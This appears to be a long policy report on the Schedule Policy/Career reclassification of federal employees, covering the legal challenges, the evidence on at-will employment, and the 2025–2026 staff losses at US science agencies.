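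Another NIH entry covers every branch chief or division director who helps set funding priorities and influences policy and budget decisions over at least $20 million in research funding. NIH distributes tens of billions of dollars a year, so this could include many of the scientists who manage its main research fields. The entry has no code numbers, so the agency must decide who meets the description, which gives it more discretion than a numbered list would.

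The Defense Department's entries also include technical titles such as "Scientist", "Computer Scientist" and "General Engineer". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of many dams, has five position descriptions for supervisory civil engineers. OMB's list has a description for a toxicologist, two for physical scientists and three for statisticians, who may well advise on regulations. The titles alone don't show whether these people shape policy or supply the facts for it.

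### Would a scientist, a grant manager or a head of AI testing qualify?

The metallurgist who runs tests at a federal laboratory should not qualify under either reading of the statute. She doesn't choose the agency's goals, write its regulations or defend its positions. Her results may change a policy, but if that were enough, the exception would cover most government researchers. The CDC entries are a reason for some caution, because the administration has already moved health scientists whose titles don't suggest a policy role. Her position would also become less secure if she joined a team drafting a safety standard, since the 2020 order lists helping to develop regulations as a sign of a policy role.

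A grant manager clearly fits the administration's interpretation. Deciding which fields of research to support is a kind of policy choice, especially for an official who sets priorities for $20 million or more. The argument that the job involves policy is weaker for a specialist who checks budgets and enforces the terms of awards. NSF's list still includes an ordinary "Grants Management Specialist", as well as two descriptions for supervisors. Under the older interpretation, none of these people would qualify, because they are career staff who expect to remain when the president changes.

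The head of a government AI testing unit is a closer case. Designing tests and reporting how models performed is technical work, but the head would probably also choose which dangers to test for, negotiate access with companies and advise political leaders on what the results mean. Those duties could count as helping to develop policy. The administration has already listed officials with comparable titles, including chief data and AI officers at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Defense Department's school system, and the director of the Defense Logistics Agency's digital and AI office. A court that accepted the administration's reading would probably accept this classification too.

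The unit's test engineers would have a stronger case for keeping their protections than its deputy head and team leaders, at least while the engineers stayed out of policy work. How managers write the position descriptions would matter a great deal. An engineer is easier to reclassify if managers write that they "advise leadership on release decisions" than if they write that the engineer measures how often a safeguard fails, even if the job is the same. The schedule would not apply to the unit's head if they belonged to the Senior Executive Service (SES), but the agency could still reassign them under the SES rules.

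### The lawsuits

Four organizations have sued over the schedule, according to Bednar. Two are unions, the American Federation of Government Employees and the National Treasury Employees Union. The others are Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the Government Accountability Project, which support whistleblowers. Most of the litigation was on hold until the president moved posts into the schedule, so the June order allowed it to proceed.

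The challengers first argue that the statutory phrase covers only political appointees. The government can answer that Congress could have written "political appointees" if it had meant only them. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges must now decide such questions themselves. As a result, neither OPM's 2026 interpretation nor the 2024 interpretation that the challengers would like to rely on carries special weight.

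#### The Horner precedent

The challengers can also cite *National Treasury Employees Union v. Horner* (1988). OPM had stopped using a competitive examination for more than 100 kinds of entry-level professional and administrative jobs and moved them into Schedule B. The law allows exceptions to the competitive service only when they are necessary and "conditions of good administration" warrant them. The D.C. Circuit held that courts could review whether OPM had met this standard, and that OPM had not adequately justified exempting all the jobs.

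*Horner* suggests that the government must justify an exemption with more than a general complaint about the civil service. The June order cites surveys in which only a quarter of supervisors believed they could remove a serious underperformer. That finding may be a reason to change the dismissal rules for everyone, but it doesn't explain why a particular epidemiologist's post should lose protection.

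The government's best answer is that the president made this decision himself. In *Horner*, the court reviewed an OPM action under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Act does not apply to the president. Under the 2020 order, OPM would have placed posts in Schedule F. Now it only makes recommendations, and the president declares in his order that the exemptions are "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration", which closely follows the statute's wording. OPM also argued in its 2025 guidance that existing case law does not limit the president's authority to define the four terms within their ordinary meaning.

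This probably makes it harder to use *Horner* to demand a separate justification for each post. The question of what the statute means remains open, because a president who relies on a power granted by Congress must stay within its limits. The agencies' written explanations to OPM could also become important evidence if a court orders their release.

#### Due process and the rule-making

The challengers also argue that tenure is itself property, so the due process right to a hearing before dismissal should extend to the loss of tenure. They have some support from *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to follow the Lloyd–La Follette Act's dismissal procedures before removing an employee from the competitive service, even if it did so by reclassifying the post.

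OPM replies that Congress repealed the relevant part of that act in 1978 and replaced it with a system that excludes policy-influencing posts. This is a serious answer to *Roth*, which interpreted a statute, but it is less convincing on the constitutional claim, because employees earned their tenure under the present system and lost it without a hearing.

Even a victory on due process might protect only the people who held the posts in June 2026. A scientist who applies for a job already in Schedule Policy/Career accepts it without tenure and so has no comparable property interest. As the original employees left, their posts would go to people the agency could dismiss at will.

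Finally, the challengers attack how OPM made the 2026 rule. Bednar, who has long criticized the policy, argues that OPM ignored or misrepresented many opposing comments. If a court agreed, it could set the rule aside and perhaps revive the 2024 safeguards. OPM could then reissue the rule with a better explanation, so this argument could delay the schedule for a long time without ending it.

Bednar expects the challengers to do better in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* later that month fits that prediction, although it did not concern ordinary career employees. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the schedule's legality, and the June order remains in force.

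### Expansion and attempts at reversal

In June 2026 the administration said it had no plans to add posts. Kupor said the schedule "cannot be a tool to remove large swaths of individuals from government", according to MeriTalk. But by July officials were working with every agency to find more posts, according to three people with knowledge of the process cited in NOTUS's *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will*.

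The State Department was among the agencies that widened their search for jobs to reclassify. In August, an employee there described the effort as "moving relatively fast" but still in its early stages (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). FedManager's *State Department Expands Schedule Policy/Career Push as Other Agencies Could Follow* reported that the department was looking at more staff in grades GS-13 and GS-14. A similar change at science agencies would matter out of proportion to the number of posts, because many experienced specialists without management duties are in those grades.

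Experts have also used job postings to work out which positions might be moved into Schedule Policy/Career next, according to Government Executive's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026). Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026) identified 137 postings on the government's jobs website on August 12 that said the person hired would or might be in the schedule. These postings are imperfect evidence, because some are for positions that had already moved and others say only that a move is possible. The president does not appear to have issued a second list by early December.

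Bednar suggests that the administration kept the first list short to improve its chances in court. If judges approve the schedule for senior supervisors, the government could then add posts less connected to policy. This is speculation about motive, but the search for more posts within weeks of the June order makes it more plausible. That search also makes the first 8,000 conversions a poor guide to how many technical staff the schedule will eventually cover.

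Opponents in Congress have tried to block such schedules by statute. The House passed the Preventing a Patronage System Act in September 2022, but the Senate did not. A later bill, the Saving the Civil Service Act, has not become law. It would limit exemptions to the schedules that existed before Schedule F and generally require an employee's written consent to a transfer. Democratic control of the Senate from January 2027 may improve the bill's chances of a vote there, but President Trump would almost certainly veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

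A future president could cancel the June order immediately, as Biden did with Schedule F. Dismissed employees would not automatically get their jobs back, and unless Congress changed the law, a later president could create the schedule again.

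## Whether easier dismissal helps or harms technical work

Career staff placed in Schedule Policy/Career become at-will employees, whom managers can dismiss without proving a cause. Supporters expect this to remove people who obstruct policy or do their jobs badly. Critics expect it to silence experts and discourage others from becoming experts. The courts will decide whether the president may put career staff in the schedule, but not whether doing so makes an agency better at skilled work. The most direct evidence on that question comes from contracting officers, Brazilian schools and state governments, so it should be applied to technical safety work with some care.

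### The case for easier dismissal

Voters choose a president, who relies on career staff to turn promises into regulations, grants and contracts. In its 2026 rule, OPM argues that voters can't remove career staff who quietly drop a policy they dislike. It says this problem might be common because career staff often decide which of their colleagues get promoted, and they work together for longer than any president serves. An ambitious official may therefore gain more by defending the agency's habits and budget than by advancing the president's priorities.

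OPM supports this with examples. The Education Department told OPM that during the first Trump administration, career staff would not constructively help draft important regulations, including those on sex discrimination in schools, so political appointees wrote most of them. James Sherk, a White House adviser who helped design Schedule F, collected similar accounts in *Tales from the Swamp* (2025). OPM also cites research on the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan, when career staff moved clean-air enforcement in the opposite direction to the one the administration wanted.

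These accounts make it credible that obstruction happens, but they don't show how often. Some come from political appointees or anonymous employees, and others describe only what people said they would do. OPM itself accepts that most federal employees carry out their duties faithfully. One commenter objected that OPM had cited no case in which an agency confronted a resister and found the existing dismissal procedures inadequate. OPM replied that the procedures must be inadequate because resistance was widespread, but resistance could be widespread because managers seldom tried to use them.

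OPM's examples of policy resistance include employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather and climate agency, who kept issuing reports at odds with the administration's policies. OPM took the example from a 2017 news article, which a commenter read as describing staff who followed legal requirements or gave candid advice. A president may reject the policy that a climate report seems to favor, but a scientist who reports a measurement accurately has not disobeyed anyone. If managers treat unwelcome findings as resistance, easier dismissal will remove opponents of the president's policies but also deprive the president of information.

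OPM has better evidence that agencies struggle to remove poor performers. It cites findings that only a quarter of supervisors thought they could remove a poor performer, and only 41 percent were confident they could remove someone for serious misconduct. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH and the CDC, reported dismissing five tenured employees for poor performance in fiscal year 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024. It has about 90,000 employees, so it dismissed an average of about one in 17,000 a year. In a 2024 survey, 30 percent of the department's staff said their unit had poor performers who typically stayed and continued to underperform.

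These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The dismissal count leaves out people who resign after a warning, and several employees in a unit may be complaining about the same colleague. Across the government, 83 percent of employees said their unit produced high-quality work always or most of the time, and about 3 percent said it rarely or never did. But good hiring alone is very unlikely to explain so few dismissals. A weak analyst on a small safety team could miss a serious fault while holding a job that a better candidate would fill.

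Critics therefore need to propose another remedy for poor performance. Some commenters suggested better training and more support for managers, but OPM replied that decades of similar recommendations had achieved little. Congress could instead shorten the improvement period and the appeals process while still requiring a stated, reviewable reason for dismissal. This would also cover more underperforming employees than Schedule Policy/Career, which applies mostly to senior posts and would leave a junior engineer, for example, under the old rules.

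### Rules that keep talent out

Some writers who want a more capable government worry more about hiring than firing. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official who wrote *Recoding America* (2023), argues that civil service procedures often screen out the people an agency needs. Personnel staff with little technical knowledge may review the résumés, and applicants may rate their own skills on a questionnaire. Pahlka often cites Jack Cable, a young security researcher who won a contest to find flaws in Air Force systems but then failed the résumé screen for a Defense Department technology team.

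At-will employment does little to address this complaint, because agencies still fill Schedule Policy/Career posts as they did before. Managers might take more chances on unusual candidates if they could easily dismiss them, but the probationary period already gives them much of that freedom. Specialists considering a pay cut to join the government would no longer have job security as a reason to accept. Agencies could let engineers assess other engineers' applications without changing dismissal protections.

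### How fear can change what experts report

Leaders rely on experts for information they can't easily check. Suppose a laboratory examines 100 AI systems, 20 of which are dangerous, and its testers detect all 20. If fear of dismissal leads the testers to approve half of the dangerous systems, the laboratory's head receives 90 favorable reports, ten of them false. The head can't tell which ten, so all 90 become less useful. This harms a president who wants to know the risks, because testers may misjudge which findings are welcome.

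Supporters of at-will employment can answer that most American engineers in private companies already work under it, and many of them report faults. OPM makes the same comparison with private-sector workers in general. But a company that ignores a fault may lose customers or face lawsuits, so its managers have a reason to listen. An engineer who leaves can often do similar work for a competitor. A government tester with access to classified threats may find no other employer that offers the same work, and so has more to lose by speaking up.

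Protection against dismissal makes it harder to fire employees for candor, one of the most severe penalties they could face, though it can't guarantee honest reports because a career supervisor can still bury a finding.

### When is it worth becoming an expert?

Job insecurity may also discourage officials from developing expertise. Much of that expertise, such as knowledge of an agency's records and procedures, has little value outside government, so an official who expects to lose the job soon has less reason to acquire it. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

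The model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay and effort. Events unfold over two periods:

1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give a new official.
2. The official decides whether to pay the cost of becoming an expert. An expert can see which policy will suit current conditions, while other officials have to guess.
3. The official makes policy, then chooses whether to stay or leave for a better-paid outside job. An official who wants to stay keeps the post with probability *p*, which represents job security.
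4. In the second period, the legislature can give an official who has become an expert more discretion than a newcomer.

Slackers never become experts, because learning is costly and they don't care about better policy. They leave after the first period for higher pay. Zealots become experts and try to stay if

(1 − pζ)[φ₁(D₁) − φ₀(D₁)] + p[r − w + φ₁(D₂) − φ₀(D₁)] > c

Here φ₁ and φ₀ are the values a zealot places on policy made with and without expertise. D₁ is a new official's discretion and D₂ is an experienced expert's. The government wage is r, the outside wage is w, and c is the cost of learning. The formula includes ζ, the share of zealots among potential officials, because a zealot who leaves may be replaced by another who also learns, which makes staying less important.

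For example, suppose that expertise makes policy worth 4 points more to a zealot when discretion is narrow. Suppose also that policy made by an experienced expert with wide discretion is worth 9 points more than policy made by an uninformed newcomer. The outside job pays 2 points more, half of potential officials are zealots, and learning means a loss of 6 points.

| Chance of keeping the job | First term | Second term | Total benefit | Does the zealot learn? |
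|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 60% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 30% | 3.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 | No |

The zealot stops learning when the chance of keeping the job falls below 40 percent. But job security isn't enough by itself. If experienced experts get no more discretion than newcomers, the 9 points fall to 4, and the total benefit is 4 points however secure the job is. Higher outside pay can also stop the zealot from learning. If the outside job pays 5 points more instead of 2, the total falls to 5.8, which is too low even with a 90 percent chance of keeping the job.

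#### What the model implies for each side

Gailmard and Patty prove that a "zealot", an official who cares about policy, will put more effort into learning if the job is more secure. In their model, the legislature must choose between clerks with no expertise or discretion and experts who use their discretion to push policy toward their own goals. It can't get neutral experts who carry out its wishes. The model therefore partly supports OPM's complaint that career staff have their own agendas, but those agendas are also why the staff bother to learn. The legislature may do better with clerks if the work is simple or the experts' goals are too far from its own.

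The model leaves out some of the benefits of easier dismissal. In it, experts and nonexperts who want to stay have the same chance of keeping their jobs, whereas a good manager with at-will power would keep the experts and dismiss the others, which could strengthen the incentive to learn. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that tenure removes one way to motivate staff. They also assume that slackers leave voluntarily because they can earn more elsewhere. If government pays them more, they will stay, and job security will protect the kind of employee OPM complains about.

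The effect of Schedule Policy/Career on learning would also depend on how often experts expect agencies to use it to dismiss people. If they believe Kupor's assurance that it is not for mass removals, and expect future presidents to show the same restraint, *p* will barely fall. If they expect each new administration to replace them, *p* could fall a great deal before anyone loses a job.

The argument applies to some AI safety skills more than others. Private laboratories will pay for people who can test AI models, so specialists have a reason to learn testing even without job security in government. Without it, they have much less reason to learn classified threat information, an agency's legal powers or its past decisions. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this line of theory to wages and promotion, and found that the right personnel policies depend heavily on whether expertise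 has value in the private sector. If private employers pay much more, an agency that offers only job security may train good testers and then lose them.

### Procurement officers under presidents of the other party

The best American evidence on whether political disagreement affects career staff's work comes from the officers who award and monitor government contracts. Spenkuch and colleagues linked personnel records and voter registrations to about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction, handled by more than 15,000 officers. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party, so lasting differences in ability between officers don't affect the comparison.

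| Outcome | Average | Change when officer and president share a party |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun, all contracts | 18.6% of initial value | −1.1 percentage points |
| Cost overrun, contracts of $25,000 or more | 28.2% of initial value | −1.8 points |
| Chance of any overrun | 23.5% | −1.1 points |
| Delay, contracts expected to last at least 148 days | 39.7% of planned duration | −1.7 points |

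There was no clear effect on cost for smaller contracts. The results were similar for Democratic and Republican officers, and for the Bush-to-Obama and Obama-to-Trump transitions. Officers did not receive harder contracts when the other party held the White House, and the link between their performance and their promotion prospects did not change.

Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely explanation. In 5.6 million responses to the government's employee survey, staff in groups with more Democrats reported greater effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. This evidence is only suggestive because the survey is anonymous, so the researchers had to estimate each person's chance of being a Democrat from their sex, minority status and department.

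Supporters of presidential control can fairly cite these results as evidence that keeping career staff who disagree with the president costs money. But the cost is modest, about $11,000 on a typical $1 million contract if the average effect applies. The findings also suggest that these officers were less motivated, and give no sign that they deliberately obstructed policy. Making their jobs less secure might not improve their morale.

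Dismissing a procurement officer would save money only if the replacement were about as capable. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) used the deaths of certain employees to estimate how an office's competence affects its federal contracts. More competent offices had fewer delays, cost overruns and renegotiations, and cooperation among colleagues seemed to be a major reason. Replacing experienced officers with politically sympathetic newcomers could therefore lose an administration more than it gained.

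The alignment effect was larger for more complex contracts, which suggests it could also matter in safety testing. But party registration is a crude measure of whether a tester agrees with an administration about AI. A tester who thinks the government is reckless might lose motivation or search harder for faults. The officers in the study also had civil service protection throughout, so the study can't show how they would have worked under the threat of dismissal.

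### Changes of party in Brazilian schools

In Brazil, a new government replaces many more of the people who deliver services. Mayors appoint about 60 percent of municipal school headmasters. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

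Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in the towns that changed party, according to a 2018 draft by Akhtari and colleagues that covers about 2,500 towns in the 2008 elections and 3,100 in 2012. They estimate that this difference is roughly a third as large as the effect of successful reforms such as smaller classes. The share of headmasters new to their posts rose by 28 percentage points within a year of the election, and the share of new teachers rose by 11 points.

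Several checks suggest that replacing staff caused much of the damage. Local schools that the mayor did not control had no unusual turnover and no fall in scores, so a general local problem such as crime or falling incomes is an unlikely explanation. Spending on education did not fall. Scores dropped whether the winning party was on the left or the right. Schools in towns that changed party had less experienced headmasters and less educated teachers, but this explained only part of the fall in scores. Staff also reported less training, fewer meetings and weaker collaboration. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the study's main results with only minor differences in computation.

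The Brazilian results are stronger evidence about replacing staff than about making them easier to dismiss. A US president could have the power to dismiss a laboratory's staff at will and rarely use it, in which case the results would be of little use in predicting the laboratory's performance. They would be more relevant if every new president replaced team leaders throughout the agency. Safety testers, like teachers, depend on routines and on colleagues who know one another's work, so a similar disruption is plausible. But its size could be very different, because test scores measure children's learning and a safety team's failures may be rare but very damaging.

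About two-thirds of the teachers had tenure, but the authorities could still transfer them between schools, much as US agencies can reassign technical staff.

### At-will employment in Georgia, Florida and Texas

Several US states adopted at-will employment long before Schedule F. Texas abolished its central personnel agency in 1985 and let each state agency manage its own staff, most of whom it could dismiss at will. Georgia ended tenure for people it hired after July 1, 1996, so the protected share of its workforce shrank gradually. In 2001 Florida moved about 16,000 managers and supervisors into at-will posts. Florida's change is the closest to Schedule Policy/Career, because it took protection away from people who already held senior jobs.

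Much of the research on these reforms relies on surveys of personnel managers. In Texas, Coggburn's *At-Will Employment in Government* (2006) found that personnel directors generally believed agencies still dismissed people for good reasons. In Georgia, Battaglio and Condrey's *Reforming Public Management* (2009) found signs that at-will employment weakened trust between staff and managers. These findings are compatible, because employees may become more cautious even if managers seldom abuse the new power.

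The state experience is a reason to doubt that at-will rules automatically bring back the spoils system, but it is weak evidence about the quality of technical work. Personnel managers may not know when an engineer has softened a report, and they have some reason to defend the system they run. Their opinions can't replace a comparison of, say, bridge inspections or laboratory errors before and after the reforms. Most state agencies also don't do work that a governor badly wants to stop, so at-will rules have faced a much easier test there than they would with a safety team under a hostile administration.

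### Are federal employees still willing to report violations?

The government's annual employee survey includes a question on whether staff can report a suspected violation of law without fear of reprisal. The answers could have given an early sign of how the 2025 personnel changes affected candor, but OPM canceled that year's survey. Outside organizations can ask the same question, but they don't have the government's full list of employees to draw a random sample from, so they depend on staff who hear about the survey and choose to answer.

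Differences in who responds can distort a survey's results considerably. Suppose 30 percent of employees fear reprisal and are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer. The survey would put the figure at 46 percent. It could also understate fear, because frightened staff may avoid any survey about their employer. A sharp change between the 2024 government survey and an outside survey in 2025 could therefore reflect a real loss of confidence, a different group of respondents or both. The government survey also missed many employees, with an average response rate of about 47 percent in earlier years.

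Even a perfect sample would measure employees' expectations, which may differ from their behavior. Some who fear reprisal report violations anyway, and others stay silent for reasons unrelated to their jobs. A technical agency could check behavior more directly by having an outside auditor compare the faults in its testers' working records with those in the reports that reach the agency's head.

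## How the science agencies lost staff in 2025 and 2026

Seven federal science agencies lost between about 15 and 33 percent of their staff from late 2024 to early 2026, compared with about 11 percent across the major federal agencies. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many in return for months of paid leave, and a hiring freeze stopped the agencies from replacing most of them. Of the seven, only NIH made large formal layoffs. Civil service law restricts dismissals, so it gave technical teams little protection against losses through resignation, retirement and unfilled vacancies.

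### Losses by agency

GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) compares OPM's headcounts for December 2024 with the numbers agencies reported for January 10, 2026. The table uses these figures where they exist and takes the starting counts for NIH and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026). The Geological Survey's figures run from September 2024 to October 2025 and come from Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. For NIST, which houses the AI testing center, the table uses a percentage from Zhang's *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026), which drew it from OPM data.

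| Agency | Staff in late 2024 | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% |
| Energy Department | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29.4% (−15.1% in OPM's data) |
| NIH | 21,445 | 16,849 | −21.4% |
| NASA | 17,999 | 14,267 | −20.7% |
| NOAA | 12,441 | 9,935 | −20.1% |
| Geological Survey | 8,417 | 6,776 | −19.5% |
| NIST | – | – | About −17% |

The Energy Department probably lost between 15 and 29 percent of its staff, but its figures and OPM's disagree. OPM's records show 14,955 employees at the end of December 2025, while the department reported only 12,431 to GAO for a date ten days later. Departures around the new year can't explain the whole gap, because the department had already reported 13,731 in October. OPM's data also show 3,100 departures during the year, while the department's show 5,038. GAO warns that its figures and OPM's may differ because the two agencies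 collected them at different times and in different ways, but it doesn't explain this case.

The original version of Zhang's article, from the American Institute of Physics, put the loss at 15 percent for the Energy Department and 17 percent for NIST. APS News printed the same article as *Federal science workforce declines sharply under Trump* (2026), but with the two numbers swapped. OPM data in Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) show a fall of 15.1 percent for the Energy Department, so the original is almost certainly right.

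The estimate of NASA's staff losses depends heavily on the date of the count. OPM's December count showed a 6.3 percent fall, because thousands of people who had agreed to leave stayed on the payroll until around the new year. Once OPM added January's data, Zhang put the loss at 24 percent, somewhat above GAO's figure.

### Deferred resignation

In an email titled "A Fork in the Road" on January 28, 2025, OPM offered to keep paying federal employees until September 30 if they agreed to resign, or until the end of the year if they were about to retire. Several agencies later made similar offers. Agencies approved about 144,000 people in the first half of 2025, and about 129,000 eventually left under the program, a third of all departures from the 22 agencies that gave GAO data. Some of the others changed their minds, and agencies canceled some approvals to avoid losing critical staff.

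A GAO official told DefenseScoop that people who took the offer usually spent five to nine months on paid leave before they formally left. Agencies therefore lost their work months before the headcount fell. NASA reported 17,438 employees in October 2025, but about 2,500 of them left through the program over the next three months. If they had the usual amount of leave, most had stopped working by the end of the summer, so roughly one in seven of the employees NASA counted in October was probably no longer working there.

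The next table, calculated from GAO's figures, gives each route's share of departures between June 29, 2025, and January 10, 2026. GAO doesn't break down departures by route for individual bureaus, so NOAA and NIST are included in the Commerce Department's figures and NIH in those for Health and Human Services.

| Agency | Departures | Deferred resignation | Other resignation or retirement | Dismissal on probation | Layoff |
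|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 404 | 79% | At most 21% | None | None |
| Energy | 3,569 | 77% | 17% | Under 2% | None |
| NASA | 3,763 | 77% | 21% | None | None |
| Commerce | 3,578 | 45% | About 40% | 3% | None |
| Health and Human Services | 11,499 | 12% | 31% | 1% | 37% |

The rows don't add up to 100 percent because the table leaves out less common ways of leaving, such as transfers, deaths and the expiry of temporary appointments. At Health and Human Services, another 9 percent of those who left resigned or retired to avoid an action such as dismissal or demotion.

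Zhang's figures cover all of 2025 and list each bureau separately. Deferred resignation accounted for more than half of departures at the Energy Department, NSF and the Geological Survey, and 63 percent at NASA before OPM added the January departures. It accounted for less than 20 percent at NOAA, NIST and NIH. About 80 of the more than 700 people who left NIST used the program. OPM recorded no layoffs there, so the rest resigned, retired, transferred or lost probationary or temporary posts. Many people at NOAA took ordinary retirement, and roughly 70 percent of its departures came in the first half of the year.

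### How voluntary were these departures?

OPM counts resignations and retirements as voluntary, but many people left under pressure. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had said he wanted civil servants to be "traumatically affected" so that they would quit. Employees considering the offer of paid leave also knew that agencies were planning layoffs, and that if they declined they might lose their jobs on worse terms.

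Others left because they could no longer do the work. Alexa Romberg, a deputy branch chief at the National Institute on Drug Abuse, part of NIH, told KFF Health News that she gave up her "dream job" in December 2025. The administration had ended grants under an initiative she led and withdrawn pending applications, and she felt she could no longer protect the research from inside. Staying to object also carried risks. More than 300 NIH officials publicly protested the administration's policies in June 2025, and NIH later put the scientist who organized the protest on leave.

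An employee who resigns generally has no dismissal to appeal. To appeal, they would have to show that the agency had effectively forced them out, which is hard after accepting months of pay. The dismissal rules in Title 5 therefore gave almost no protection to the largest group of people who left NASA, NSF and the Energy Department.

### The probationary firings

Agencies began dismissing probationary employees in February 2025, after OPM told them to list everyone on probation and decide whom to keep. NOAA fired hundreds of people, about 5 percent of its staff, according to Eos. They included forecasters and two flight directors for the Hurricane Hunters, the crews who fly into storms to collect data.

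Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate the people they had fired, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 one of those courts, in California, ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to dismiss their staff, but it did not require agencies to take back many of those fired. The government appealed. The other case ended after an appeals court found that the states that brought it had no right to sue. Some employees were fired and reinstated several times, and a few did not return to work until December.

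The 22 agencies reported 6,697 dismissals during probation in 2025, 1.8 percent of all departures. This figure probably understates how many people the firings affected, because it seems to leave out those who returned. It also excludes resignations, which accounted for most departures of probationary employees.

| Agency | Probationary employees, December 2024 | December 2025 | Share of probationary staff who left in 2025 | Share of all staff who left |
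|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 3,602 | 1,723 | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| NOAA | 2,261 | 1,039 | 38.3% | 22.5% |
| Energy | 4,301 | 2,062 | 34.3% | 19.0% |

GAO's probationary category includes employees who have finished probation but don't yet have full career status. The numbers fell partly because people completed their required service and the hiring freeze kept others from replacing them. Even so, each of these agencies ended 2025 with fewer than half as many employees in this category as a year earlier.

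The number of scientists among them is less certain. OPM's records show that the Energy Department had 12 physical scientists with less than a year's service in 2025, down from 116 in 2024. But OPM withheld the length of service of more than 200 employees, so the true number could be much higher.

### The nuclear weapons staff

The best-known of these firings took place at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Its federal employees supervise the contractors who build and maintain the warheads. In mid-February 2025 the department dismissed probationary staff there, including people who oversaw the safety of the stockpile. The press reported 300 to 350 dismissals, but the department said there were fewer than 50.

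The agency began to reverse the decision within about a day, and its acting head soon withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. Managers had trouble reaching some of the staff, who had already lost access to their work email. The speed of the reversal suggests that officials dismissed these employees without first checking what their jobs involved. The notice period for a tenured employee would have given managers time to find the mistake.

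The agency continued to shrink after the recall. By October 2026 it had lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring, according to GAO findings reported by Newhouse (2026) in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. GAO also found that the reductions had led the agency to scale back its oversight of how contractors protect nuclear material. The later staff losses attracted much less attention than the firings, although they lasted far longer.

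### Layoffs

Formal layoffs were rare at six of the seven agencies. According to Zhang, NIH laid off 807 people in 2025, NASA 13 and NSF four. OPM recorded none at the Energy Department, NOAA, NIST or the Geological Survey. Even at NIH, layoffs made up about 17 percent of departures, and many of the people laid off were not researchers. Contracting and program management lost 340 people, writing and editing 62, and public affairs 50, compared with 71 in general health science. Losing contracting staff could still delay research.

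The administration had planned to go further. In February 2025 the president told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs. A federal court in California paused the layoffs at about 20 agencies in May, but the Supreme Court lifted the pause in July. The Department of Health and Human Services then completed most of its layoffs, and 4,299 people had left by early October.

A second attempt at layoffs failed. During the 43-day shutdown that began in October 2025, the Energy, Commerce and Health departments together sent about 1,300 layoff notices. The same California court blocked the layoffs within weeks. Congress then canceled all layoff notices issued between October 1 and November 12 and barred agencies from starting new layoffs until the end of January 2026.

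Opponents could stop these layoffs partly because a layoff takes effect only after a notice period, which gives unions time to sue and Congress time to act. A resignation offer gives opponents much less to challenge because each employee agrees to leave. The administration also had less need for layoffs once so many people had resigned.

### The hiring freeze

Agencies normally replace the people they lose each year. President Trump froze most federal hiring on his first day back in office and later extended the freeze indefinitely, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. According to Pew Research Center, hiring across the government fell from 263,433 people in 2024 to 116,912 in 2025, while departures rose from 192,562 to 348,219. The fall in hiring accounts for almost half of the workforce's shift from growth to decline.

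The science agencies hired even less. From January 2025 to early January 2026, the Energy Department lost about 10 people for each one it hired, NASA about 11 and NSF about 15. NASA hired 25 people in the second half of 2025. The government could still recruit quickly where the administration wanted more staff. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was largely exempt from the freeze, grew from 24,025 employees to 30,064 between October and January.

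A hiring freeze is also hard to challenge under civil service law, which protects people who already hold jobs but gives nobody the right to make an agency fill an empty post. If a laboratory's only specialist in an instrument retires during a freeze, the agency may lose the ability to use that instrument without having dismissed anyone.

### How many scientists left?

Headcounts include accountants and receptionists as well as researchers. Zhang reports that the science agencies lost the most people in administration and in program management and analysis, but they also lost thousands of engineers, health scientists and physical scientists. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 percent in one year, after falling by 8 percent between 1998 and 2024.

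The journal Science found that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and health fields left the federal government in 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. That was 14 percent of the federal employees who had such doctorates at the end of 2024. Few lost their jobs in layoffs. Most resigned or retired, including academics whose temporary research posts the government had ended.

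This 14 percent includes everyone who left and doesn't subtract new hires, so it is not comparable with the net losses in the first table. Counted the same way, between 14 and 15 percent of the whole federal workforce left, so scientists with doctorates left at about the same rate as other employees. But their departures more than doubled from the previous year, while departures across the government rose by about 81 percent.

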